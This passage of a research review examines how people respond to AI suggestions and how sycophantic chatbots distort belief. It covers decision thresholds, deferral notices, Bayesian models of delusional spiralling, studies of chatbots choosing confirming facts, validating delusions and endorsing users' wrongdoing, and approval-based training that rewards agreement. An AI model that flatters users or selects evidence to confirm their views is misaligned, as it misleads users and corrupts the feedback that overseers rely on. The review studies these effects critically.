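In the real experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with no AI, all three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, with the largest drop when the recommendation included an explanation and signs of uncertainty. The evidence-only version lowered it by 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no different.

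Whether the shift did any harm depends on the task. People without AI were already strict, with a threshold of 1.16 in Benk and Miller's model, so the recommendations made them less strict but not lenient. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of error were equally serious, a threshold closer to zero would be an improvement. In a criminal investigation, where a false match could mean accusing an innocent person, the same shift could be dangerous.

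The experiment also gives stronger evidence that recommendations lower the threshold than it does that removing them solves the problem. The plausible ranges for the evidence-only version and the plain recommendation overlap. Decisions also took longer with evidence alone, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though only the first gain was statistically significant. The paper treats this gap as overreliance, although seeing the answers did not make people less accurate when the model was wrong. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each problem without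 seeing the model's answers.

### What a correction costs

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require finding the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that extra work with 2,784 people in the United States. On each screen, participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models make on such tables.

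The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then checked seven more suggestions, four of them wrong, and the researchers measured performance on those seven.

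Having to enter a value led people to reject fewer suggestions. In the simple comparison, they accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). In a regression that controlled for other factors, accuracy was unchanged. The abstract describes reduced engagement and a greater tendency to accept incorrect suggestions, but omits that overall accuracy did not fall.

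This looks like another shift in the decision threshold, with the extra work making people demand stronger evidence before they called the AI wrong, although Beck and colleagues did not analyse it that way. If the AI is usually right, this may well raise accuracy, because people have more chances to reject a correct suggestion than to miss a wrong one. However, a larger share of the remaining errors will be wrong suggestions that people accepted, and these are the errors that matter if the answers become training data.

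The form also affects what a later model can learn from the record. If people only mark errors, the record shows that a figure is wrong but not what the right one is. Requiring them to enter a value adds the correction, but they flag fewer errors.

People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Review by people like these would therefore remove most careless mistakes and leave most conceptual ones, which are more likely to repeat in the same direction.

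Attitudes to AI affected people's judgements more than the form did. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed some participants about AI and automation. People with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent. More sceptical people caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This fits the earlier finding that people with positive attitudes to AI were worse at spotting synthetic faces.

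Sceptics would not necessarily make better reviewers elsewhere. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it usually would. If the AI were right 95% of the time, sceptics would lose much more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and more than half the participants had not taken the survey. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already trying hard or thought they had little chance of winning it.

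### When the AI withholds a suggestion

One way to keep wrong AI suggestions from misleading people is to hide those that are likely to be wrong. Developers often test this method, called selective prediction, in simulations that assume people will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

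The clinicians treated simulated patients, based on real ones, who had acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, one randomly assigned group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a notice that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions likely to be wrong. The results below cover only those predictions:

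| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The third column is the false-positive rate (unneeded treatments), and the fourth is the false-negative rate (missed treatments). Showing the wrong predictions clearly hurt accuracy. Withholding them recovered part of the loss and brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI. But clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as the group that saw the wrong predictions, and more than they did without AI.

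Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI shows a high score for pneumonia but defers on heart failure. The clinician may take the missing score as a hint that heart failure is unlikely, or may focus on the diagnosis shown on the screen. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral could hide either a positive or a negative prediction, but it is harder to ignore a missing score when making a real decision than to acknowledge this on a form.

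Prior experience with decision support tools may help. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with deferral than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but only 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups formally, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

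Two features of the design also limit the main result. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and their mechanism withheld every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses and would have to guess which predictions were wrong, so it would let some errors through and hide more correct predictions.

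A decision made after the AI defers has no AI prediction recorded with it, so a developer might treat it as independent judgement and use it to train or test the next model. The experiment suggests that it isn't fully independent, because the deferral notice changes what clinicians do.

### First impressions of the AI

People also form a view of the AI as they use it, but Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that its early performance doesn't strongly affect how they treat its later suggestions. Whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all correct made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. With nearly 2,800 participants, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect.

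One possible reason is that people judged each suggestion on its own. Another is that they already had views about AI that three examples could not change, which would fit the result on attitudes. People also had to notice the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become suspicious.

Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) that found the opposite. People relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Both results can be right. When an AI is reliably good at one kind of case and bad at another, people can learn the pattern, but those who see the good cases first may trust the AI too much on other cases. People can generalise much less from three miscellaneous errors in a row.

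An experiment with 240 people gives more direct evidence of how trust changes. Each person used an AI for ten grammar, ten travel-planning and ten picture questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average by too little.

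The benchmark was Bayesian updating, a rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten past answers. After one wrong answer, the new estimate should be 7/11, or about 64%. In the experiment, people changed their estimates on average about half as much as they should have under this rule.

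In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed all 7,200 trials and found that this average combines two very different responses. In 67% of trials, people did not change their estimate at all. When they did change it, usually after a result that surprised them, they moved it about 95% as far as the benchmark.

Someone whose confidence fell from 70% to 67% might not bother to move the slider, so an unchanged number doesn't prove that their belief stayed the same. Biswas and colleagues cannot distinguish unreported changes like this from real inertia. The 95% figure covers only trials where people moved the slider, so it doesn't show that they are nearly ideal learners who sometimes fail to pay attention.

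In the reanalysis, first impressions had a small effect at most. People changed their estimates in about 37% of the first three trials of each task and in 29 to 33% of the later ones, so they were somewhat more responsive early on but did not stop learning. Whether the AI's first answer was correct did not predict whose estimates would stay flat. These findings and Beck and colleagues' null result make lock-in after a few early answers seem unlikely, at least within a short session.

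Unchanged estimates are more worrying than early ones. At the start of a task, people who never changed their estimate were off by about 30 percentage points, much like everyone else. By the end, they were still off by about 30 points, while people who had changed their estimate at least once were off by 21.

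## How answers chosen to fit a user's belief create false confidence

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave the same suggestion to everyone who saw a given case. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user has just said. For example, the AI repeated diagnoses that physicians had pasted into the chat. A physician who took the repeated diagnosis as independent confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice.

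Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat this kind of sycophancy as a sampling problem. The user states a hypothesis, the chatbot supplies evidence selected to fit it, and the user treats that evidence as though it had been selected independently of the hypothesis. This is enough to mislead a user who reasons perfectly and has no confirmation bias, even if everything the chatbot says is true.

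### Why the average belief gets no closer to the truth

Suppose a user has seen some initial data, *d₀*, and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d₀*). The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h\**, choosing each with the probability they give it. The chatbot replies with new data, *d₁*, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) = *p*(*d₁* | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d₀*) / Σ *p*(*d₁* | *h′*) × *p*(*h′* | *d₀*)

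The denominator adds up all the hypotheses *h′*. It is the probability the user gave to seeing *d₁* before the chatbot answered.

An impartial chatbot ignores *h\** and draws *d₁* from the process that actually generates the data. Over many rounds, the user's belief moves to the hypothesis that best matches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws *d₁* from *p*(*d* | *h\**), so it shows the user what they would expect to see if they were right.

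Across many such users, some state one hypothesis and some another, so the share who see a particular *d₁* is Σ *p*(*d₁* | *h\**) × *p*(*h\** | *d₀*). This is the same sum as the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel when the users' updated beliefs are averaged, and adding up every possible *d₁* leaves *p*(*h* | *d₀*), the belief the users started with. The calculation doesn't include the real process, so the truth cannot affect the average.

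For example, suppose 100 users each think explanation A is 60% likely and explanation B is 40% likely. A fact favouring A turns up 60% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. Sixty users say A, and 60% of them (36) get a fact favouring A. Forty say B, and 40% of them (16) get a fact favouring A. Belief in A rises to 69% among the 52 users who get a fact favouring A, and falls to 50% among the 48 who get a fact favouring B. The average belief in A is still 60%, whichever explanation is true.

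A user who keeps saying A keeps getting facts drawn as if A were true, and after enough rounds is nearly certain of A. The same happens with B. In the long run, about 60 of the 100 users are sure of A and 40 are sure of B, though as a group they know no more than they did at the start.

The exact cancellation depends on people stating each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If all 100 users instead stated their favourite, A, average belief in A would rise to about 62% after one fact, and eventually everyone would be sure of A. That would be an improvement if A were true, but they would become just as sure if it were false.

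### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the number-triple task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more triples, one at a time, and they guessed again after each. A natural first guess is "numbers rising by 2", which is too narrow. A triple like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the hidden rule, so it can't show that the guess is wrong, but 2-8-14 can.

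The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| Triples the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions about which triples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

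In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking and make them feel intelligent but none about the triples, 11.8% of people found the rule. Praise alone doesn't seem to have hurt performance more than the default chatbot did, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone.

The evidence for some of the differences in the discovery ranking is weak. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that confirming triples would do worse than contradicting ones, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Its much larger gap from the random triples was very unlikely to be due to chance, but that comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically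 equivalent, but the margin they used, 11.9 percentage points, was about twice the default group's discovery rate, so the test could hardly have failed to find equivalence.

The confidence results are stronger, because the difference between confirming and contradicting triples was large, significant and predicted in advance. It also held among people who never found the rule. Their confidence in their wrong answers rose by 10.5 points when the chatbot chose triples that fit those answers, and fell by 15.8 points when the triples contradicted them.

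More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group, perhaps because random triples were frustrating. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If a similar share of the random group gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%. That's still four times the default chatbot's rate, so drop-out probably doesn't explain the main result.

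A bigger limitation is that nobody did the task without a chatbot. The abstract's claim that default behaviour "suppressed discovery" is therefore relative to random examples, which few people would get in ordinary life. It's also unclear whether the default chatbot was agreeing with the user. After 2-4-6, a language model might offer 8-10-12 because it continues the pattern. The effect on the user would be the same, but training the model to be less agreeable might not fix it.

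### How true facts can support a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two answers, choosing each with the probability they currently give it.
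2. The chatbot collects some facts that bear on the question. In the simulations it collects two.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In a sycophantic reply, it picks whatever will most strengthen the answer the user just voiced. Otherwise it picks at random and reports truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins from there.

Suppose the chatbot has two facts to choose from that day, a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If a user says they're worried about the flu shot, the chatbot tells them about the allergic reaction. It would have told them about the study if they had said vaccines were safe, so it isn't trying to turn anyone against vaccines.

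In the simulations, each fact points to the true answer 60% of the time and to the false one 40%. A fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the answer it supports is true (0.6 / 0.4). A user who thinks the chatbot picks facts at random multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 for each supporting fact. If the user starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, they reach 60% after one supporting fact, 77% after three and 92% after six. Twelve raise the odds to about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), which is more than 99%. Only the net number matters, so 20 facts for an answer and 8 against it have the same effect as 12 for it.

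Now suppose the user gives the false answer to a chatbot that states only true facts. If the chatbot picked facts at random, 40% of them would support the user's answer. If it has two facts to choose from and reports a supportive one whenever it can, that share rises to 64%, because both facts point to the truth only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

The same habit helps a user who voices the true answer, because the chatbot then reports a misleading fact only when both facts mislead, which happens 16% of the time. Since users voice what they believe, these settings imply a tipping point at about 71% confidence in the false answer. Below it, a user gets mostly facts against the false answer and the bias tends to fade, while above it they get mostly facts in favour and the bias tends to grow.

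An undecided user needs only three more misleading facts than truthful ones to cross the tipping point. If every reply is sycophantic and the conversation lasts long enough, about 15% of undecided users will at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with under 1% if the chatbot picks facts at random. A wider choice of facts makes this worse. With five facts to choose from, far fewer than a chatbot with web search usually has, the tipping point falls to 54%, so almost any lean towards the false answer tends to grow.

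Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to all of them. They counted how often users ever reached 99% confidence in the false answer, and compared this with the rate for an impartial chatbot. They also tried two remedies, restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning the user:

| | Unsuspecting user | User who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic |
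|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Rises with sycophancy, up to 50% | Much lower, but above the impartial rate when 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Chatbot states only true facts | Lower, but above the impartial rate even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic | Lower than for an unsuspecting user, but above the impartial rate once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

Both remedies helped, but neither solved the problem. When the chatbot could invent facts, warned users were safer with a very sycophantic one, because they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting it. Warned users were misled more often by a chatbot limited to true facts than by one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective use of facts is harder to detect when every fact is real. Making chatbots more accurate could therefore remove a clue that would alert a careful user.

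In the model, unsuspecting users fell into fewer of these spirals when the chatbot invented facts at random than when it invented facts to agree with them. So agreement did harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

Real chatbots do sometimes invent support for a user's claim. In a test they describe in Stuff (2026), researchers talked to five leading models about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels and slipped in plausible false details, often as a fond memory of a scene that didn't exist. According to *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a Rochester Institute of Technology news item, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated such falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude resisted them best. For one recurring false claim, about a Hitler reference, a follow-up nudge raised agreement by 28%.

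### What an ideal user can tell us about real ones

The model shows that a flattering chatbot can lead people into delusional spiralling even if they aren't stupid, lazy or prone to wishful thinking. But it can't be used to estimate how many people will spiral. The rates depend on how informative each fact is, how long people talk and how undecided they are at the start, and Chandra and colleagues chose plausible values for these settings rather than measuring them.

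They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because real users can ask a friend, ask the chatbot to argue the other side, or get bored, and the simulated user does none of these. Updating too little may also protect real people. In the experiment on trust in an AI across three kinds of task, people adjusted their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Someone who adjusted their log odds by half as much for each fact would need 23 net facts instead of 12 to reach 99%.

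In other ways, the simulated user has an easier task than a real person. The warned user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its facts and only has to work out how often the chatbot is sycophantic. No public warning could give people that much detail. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

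### Selected facts and sycophantic advice in tests on people

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether mostly true statements can strengthen a false belief. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. When the instructions didn't require accuracy, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points.

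The accuracy instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims in conversations promoting a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%. The remaining false claims may explain part of the 4.6-point rise in belief. But that figure also includes the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it raised led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the accuracy instruction. So selecting facts persuades real people, though less effectively than both selecting and inventing them.

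This experiment covers only part of the loop. GPT-4o was instructed to persuade, and it argued for the theory whether or not the user became more receptive, while a sycophantic chatbot would adapt to the user's views. The new beliefs were also fairly easy to reverse. In the two studies where GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. A correction would probably be harder to write for a case built from true statements, because there would be few individual claims to refute.

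The best test of ordinary sycophantic advice suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill, and others depended on preferences, such as how much money to send a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the rest without one.

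The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's initial leaning. If people had taken these at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot, and using it shrank that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. People's answers also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

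A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. This removed nearly all of the benefit, leaving the gap about the same as without a chatbot. A rough extrapolation from just these two results suggests that advice would start to push people apart when about 80% of it supports them. This fits the rule-guessing experiment, where a chatbot that showed only confirming triples gave people nothing to correct their first guess. By contrast, more than a third of the considerations in the conversations here went against the user.

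Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect chatbots to flatter them and adjust for it, while still learning from what the chatbot says. This would make real users more like the warned user in the simulations than the unsuspecting one. Their evidence is indirect. People who use AI at least weekly benefited more than people who rarely use it, which we would expect if experience teaches them to discount flattery. The share of supporting considerations also predicted the effect better than flattery did. This fits the hint from the rule-guessing experiment that praise matters less than the choice of evidence.

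The chatbot wasn't unusual either. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026, every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations, though most were somewhat less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment. The most important difference from the worrying cases is probably that these conversations were short. They were also about new decisions in which few people had much personal stake, and Conlon and Schwardmann say the results could differ for topics tied to a person's identity.

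### Delusional spirals in real conversations

In the worrying cases, people talk to a chatbot for weeks or months and come to hold beliefs far removed from reality. Much of the evidence comes through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The studies below all draw on it to some extent, so their samples aren't independent, and they can't show how common such cases are.

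*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people or those close to them had sent to the group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs, and 50 of those also described the chatbot validating the beliefs. In the other 52 cases, the chatbot may have validated the beliefs without anyone mentioning it, or the beliefs may have developed without validation. The reports are unverified, and about a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so some people might have become ill without a chatbot.

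Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a language model to label 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but that category includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in many harmless conversations. It is more telling that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

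The chatbots in these logs may have influenced the users or only echoed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to almost the same logs. The model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then wears off. A version with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. In the table below, the half-life is the number of turns before half of a push wears off. The last column is the average effect of all earlier pushes of that kind on the odds that a message is delusional.

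| Influence | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 turns | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 turns | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier text had the largest lasting influence. In the simulated conversations, by contrast, the chatbot had no memory, and only the user's belief carried over from one round to the next. If the statistical model is right, a chatbot could stop flattering the user and still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it had already written.

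Mehta and colleagues measured which messages tend to follow which, so their analysis of the logs can't establish whether the user and the AI influence each other. A conversation that stays on the subject of a conscious AI for an hour will contain long runs of delusional messages even if neither side influences the other. Testing for this influence by deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

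Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's side, though. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had models write the next reply in each. On the measures of delusional content, the original chatbots had scored 86%, and GPT-5.4 scored 16%. That gap overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their bad replies. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50% when it answered again. The fairer comparison is therefore 50% with 16%, which is still a large drop. One version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%.

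GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content also rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, even after they accounted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. This is better evidence than the logs that a long history can make a model produce more delusional content, because the researchers controlled how much history the model saw. However, an older chatbot had written most of the earlier replies, so the test shows how GPT-5.4 behaves when it joins a conversation that has already gone wrong, not how often its own conversations would go wrong.

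## How users' reactions teach the system to agree

Chatbots agree with users partly because of the retraining loop, in which developers train later versions on people's reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and return visits. If people rate an answer more highly because it fits their beliefs, those beliefs enter the training data as if they were judgements of quality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier research in which people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful.

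### Judging an answer that disagrees

People seem to hold disagreement against a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 3,285 people encountered chatbots that either validated or challenged their political views. Participants saw the challenging chatbots as highly biased, which was reasonable because those chatbots opposed people whatever they believed. But participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased, even though these also presented the facts one-sidedly.

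Users can reasonably trust a chatbot somewhat less after it disagrees with them. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin flip. By Bayes' rule, the user should then think the chatbot 60% likely to be reliable if it agrees with the claim, and 34% likely if it disagrees. If the claim is false, this sound reasoning leads the user to trust the chatbot less for a correct answer. A thumbs-down based on that impression would train the next version away from the correct answer.

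People don't necessarily ignore advice they rate poorly, however. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then rank them again. The further people's first ranking was from the AI's, the less correct they judged its advice, but the more they moved towards it. Those who started further away had more room to move, so this isn't evidence that disagreement is especially persuasive. It does mean ratings can be a poor guide to how much an answer influenced someone.

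### Approval for taking the user's side

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their main finding was that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that is easy to misread.

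On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher and more than twice the human rate. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled that the poster was in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is a difference in percentage points.

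For the advice questions and harmful actions, these rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so the 87% describes only the minority of answers in which models took a side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

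| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

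The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew far more about the situation than the chatbot did, but they were still substantial for a single short conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received endorsing replies from the chatbot, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

Neither changing the tone nor labelling the reply as human made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People gave higher ratings to replies labelled as human, but endorsements still affected them when the reply was labelled as AI. Some described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which fits what Rathje and colleagues found about politics.

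*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap between opinion and effect. The experiment recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a statement of the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on their judgement of the dispute.

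### What the comparison leaves out

Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this doesn't show the effect of using AI compared with deciding without it. Part of the difference could come from critical chatbots making people more willing to apologise, rather than from sycophantic ones making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a real difficulty, but a group that received no advice would have avoided it.

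It is also hard to say how much of the shift was an error. The imagined dilemmas had a community verdict to compare with, but nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot that criticises everyone will make some people take the blame for things that weren't their fault. So the live-chat experiment shows that a chatbot can move people's judgement in either direction, but not which group ended up closer to the truth.

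The political experiments have a similar problem. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that the shifts came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. The results are therefore a better guide to what a more sycophantic product could do than to what existing products were doing.

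Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion. Chatbots could have this moderating effect and still flatter users, because a model has plenty of expert opinion to draw on about vaccines but usually has only one friend's account of an argument between two friends.

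The most useful finding for training from Rathje and colleagues may be that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove people's enjoyment. A developer who responded to complaints about flattery by making the model less gushing could make it less enjoyable without removing most of its effect on people's beliefs. Enjoyment ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because people weren't reacting to the part of the answer that misled them.

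### How much agreement people want

The evidence suggests that people's preference for more agreement levels off somewhere around how much ordinary chatbots already agree with them. If people always preferred more, training on approval would keep making models more sycophantic.

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They asked each version factual questions and then pressed it repeatedly to accept a wrong or alternative answer. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the one with no special instructions scored 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one scored 8.7%.

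They then randomly assigned each participant to one version. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. The accuracy-first version didn't lead to significantly better emails, so these users lost no measurable quality by preferring the others. But each study had only about 50 people per version and could easily have missed moderate differences.

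Conlon and Schwardmann have stronger evidence on the same point, because their participants' answers could affect which chatbot they got. After each decision, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future decision. They found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the default. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

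*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions (the default). People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

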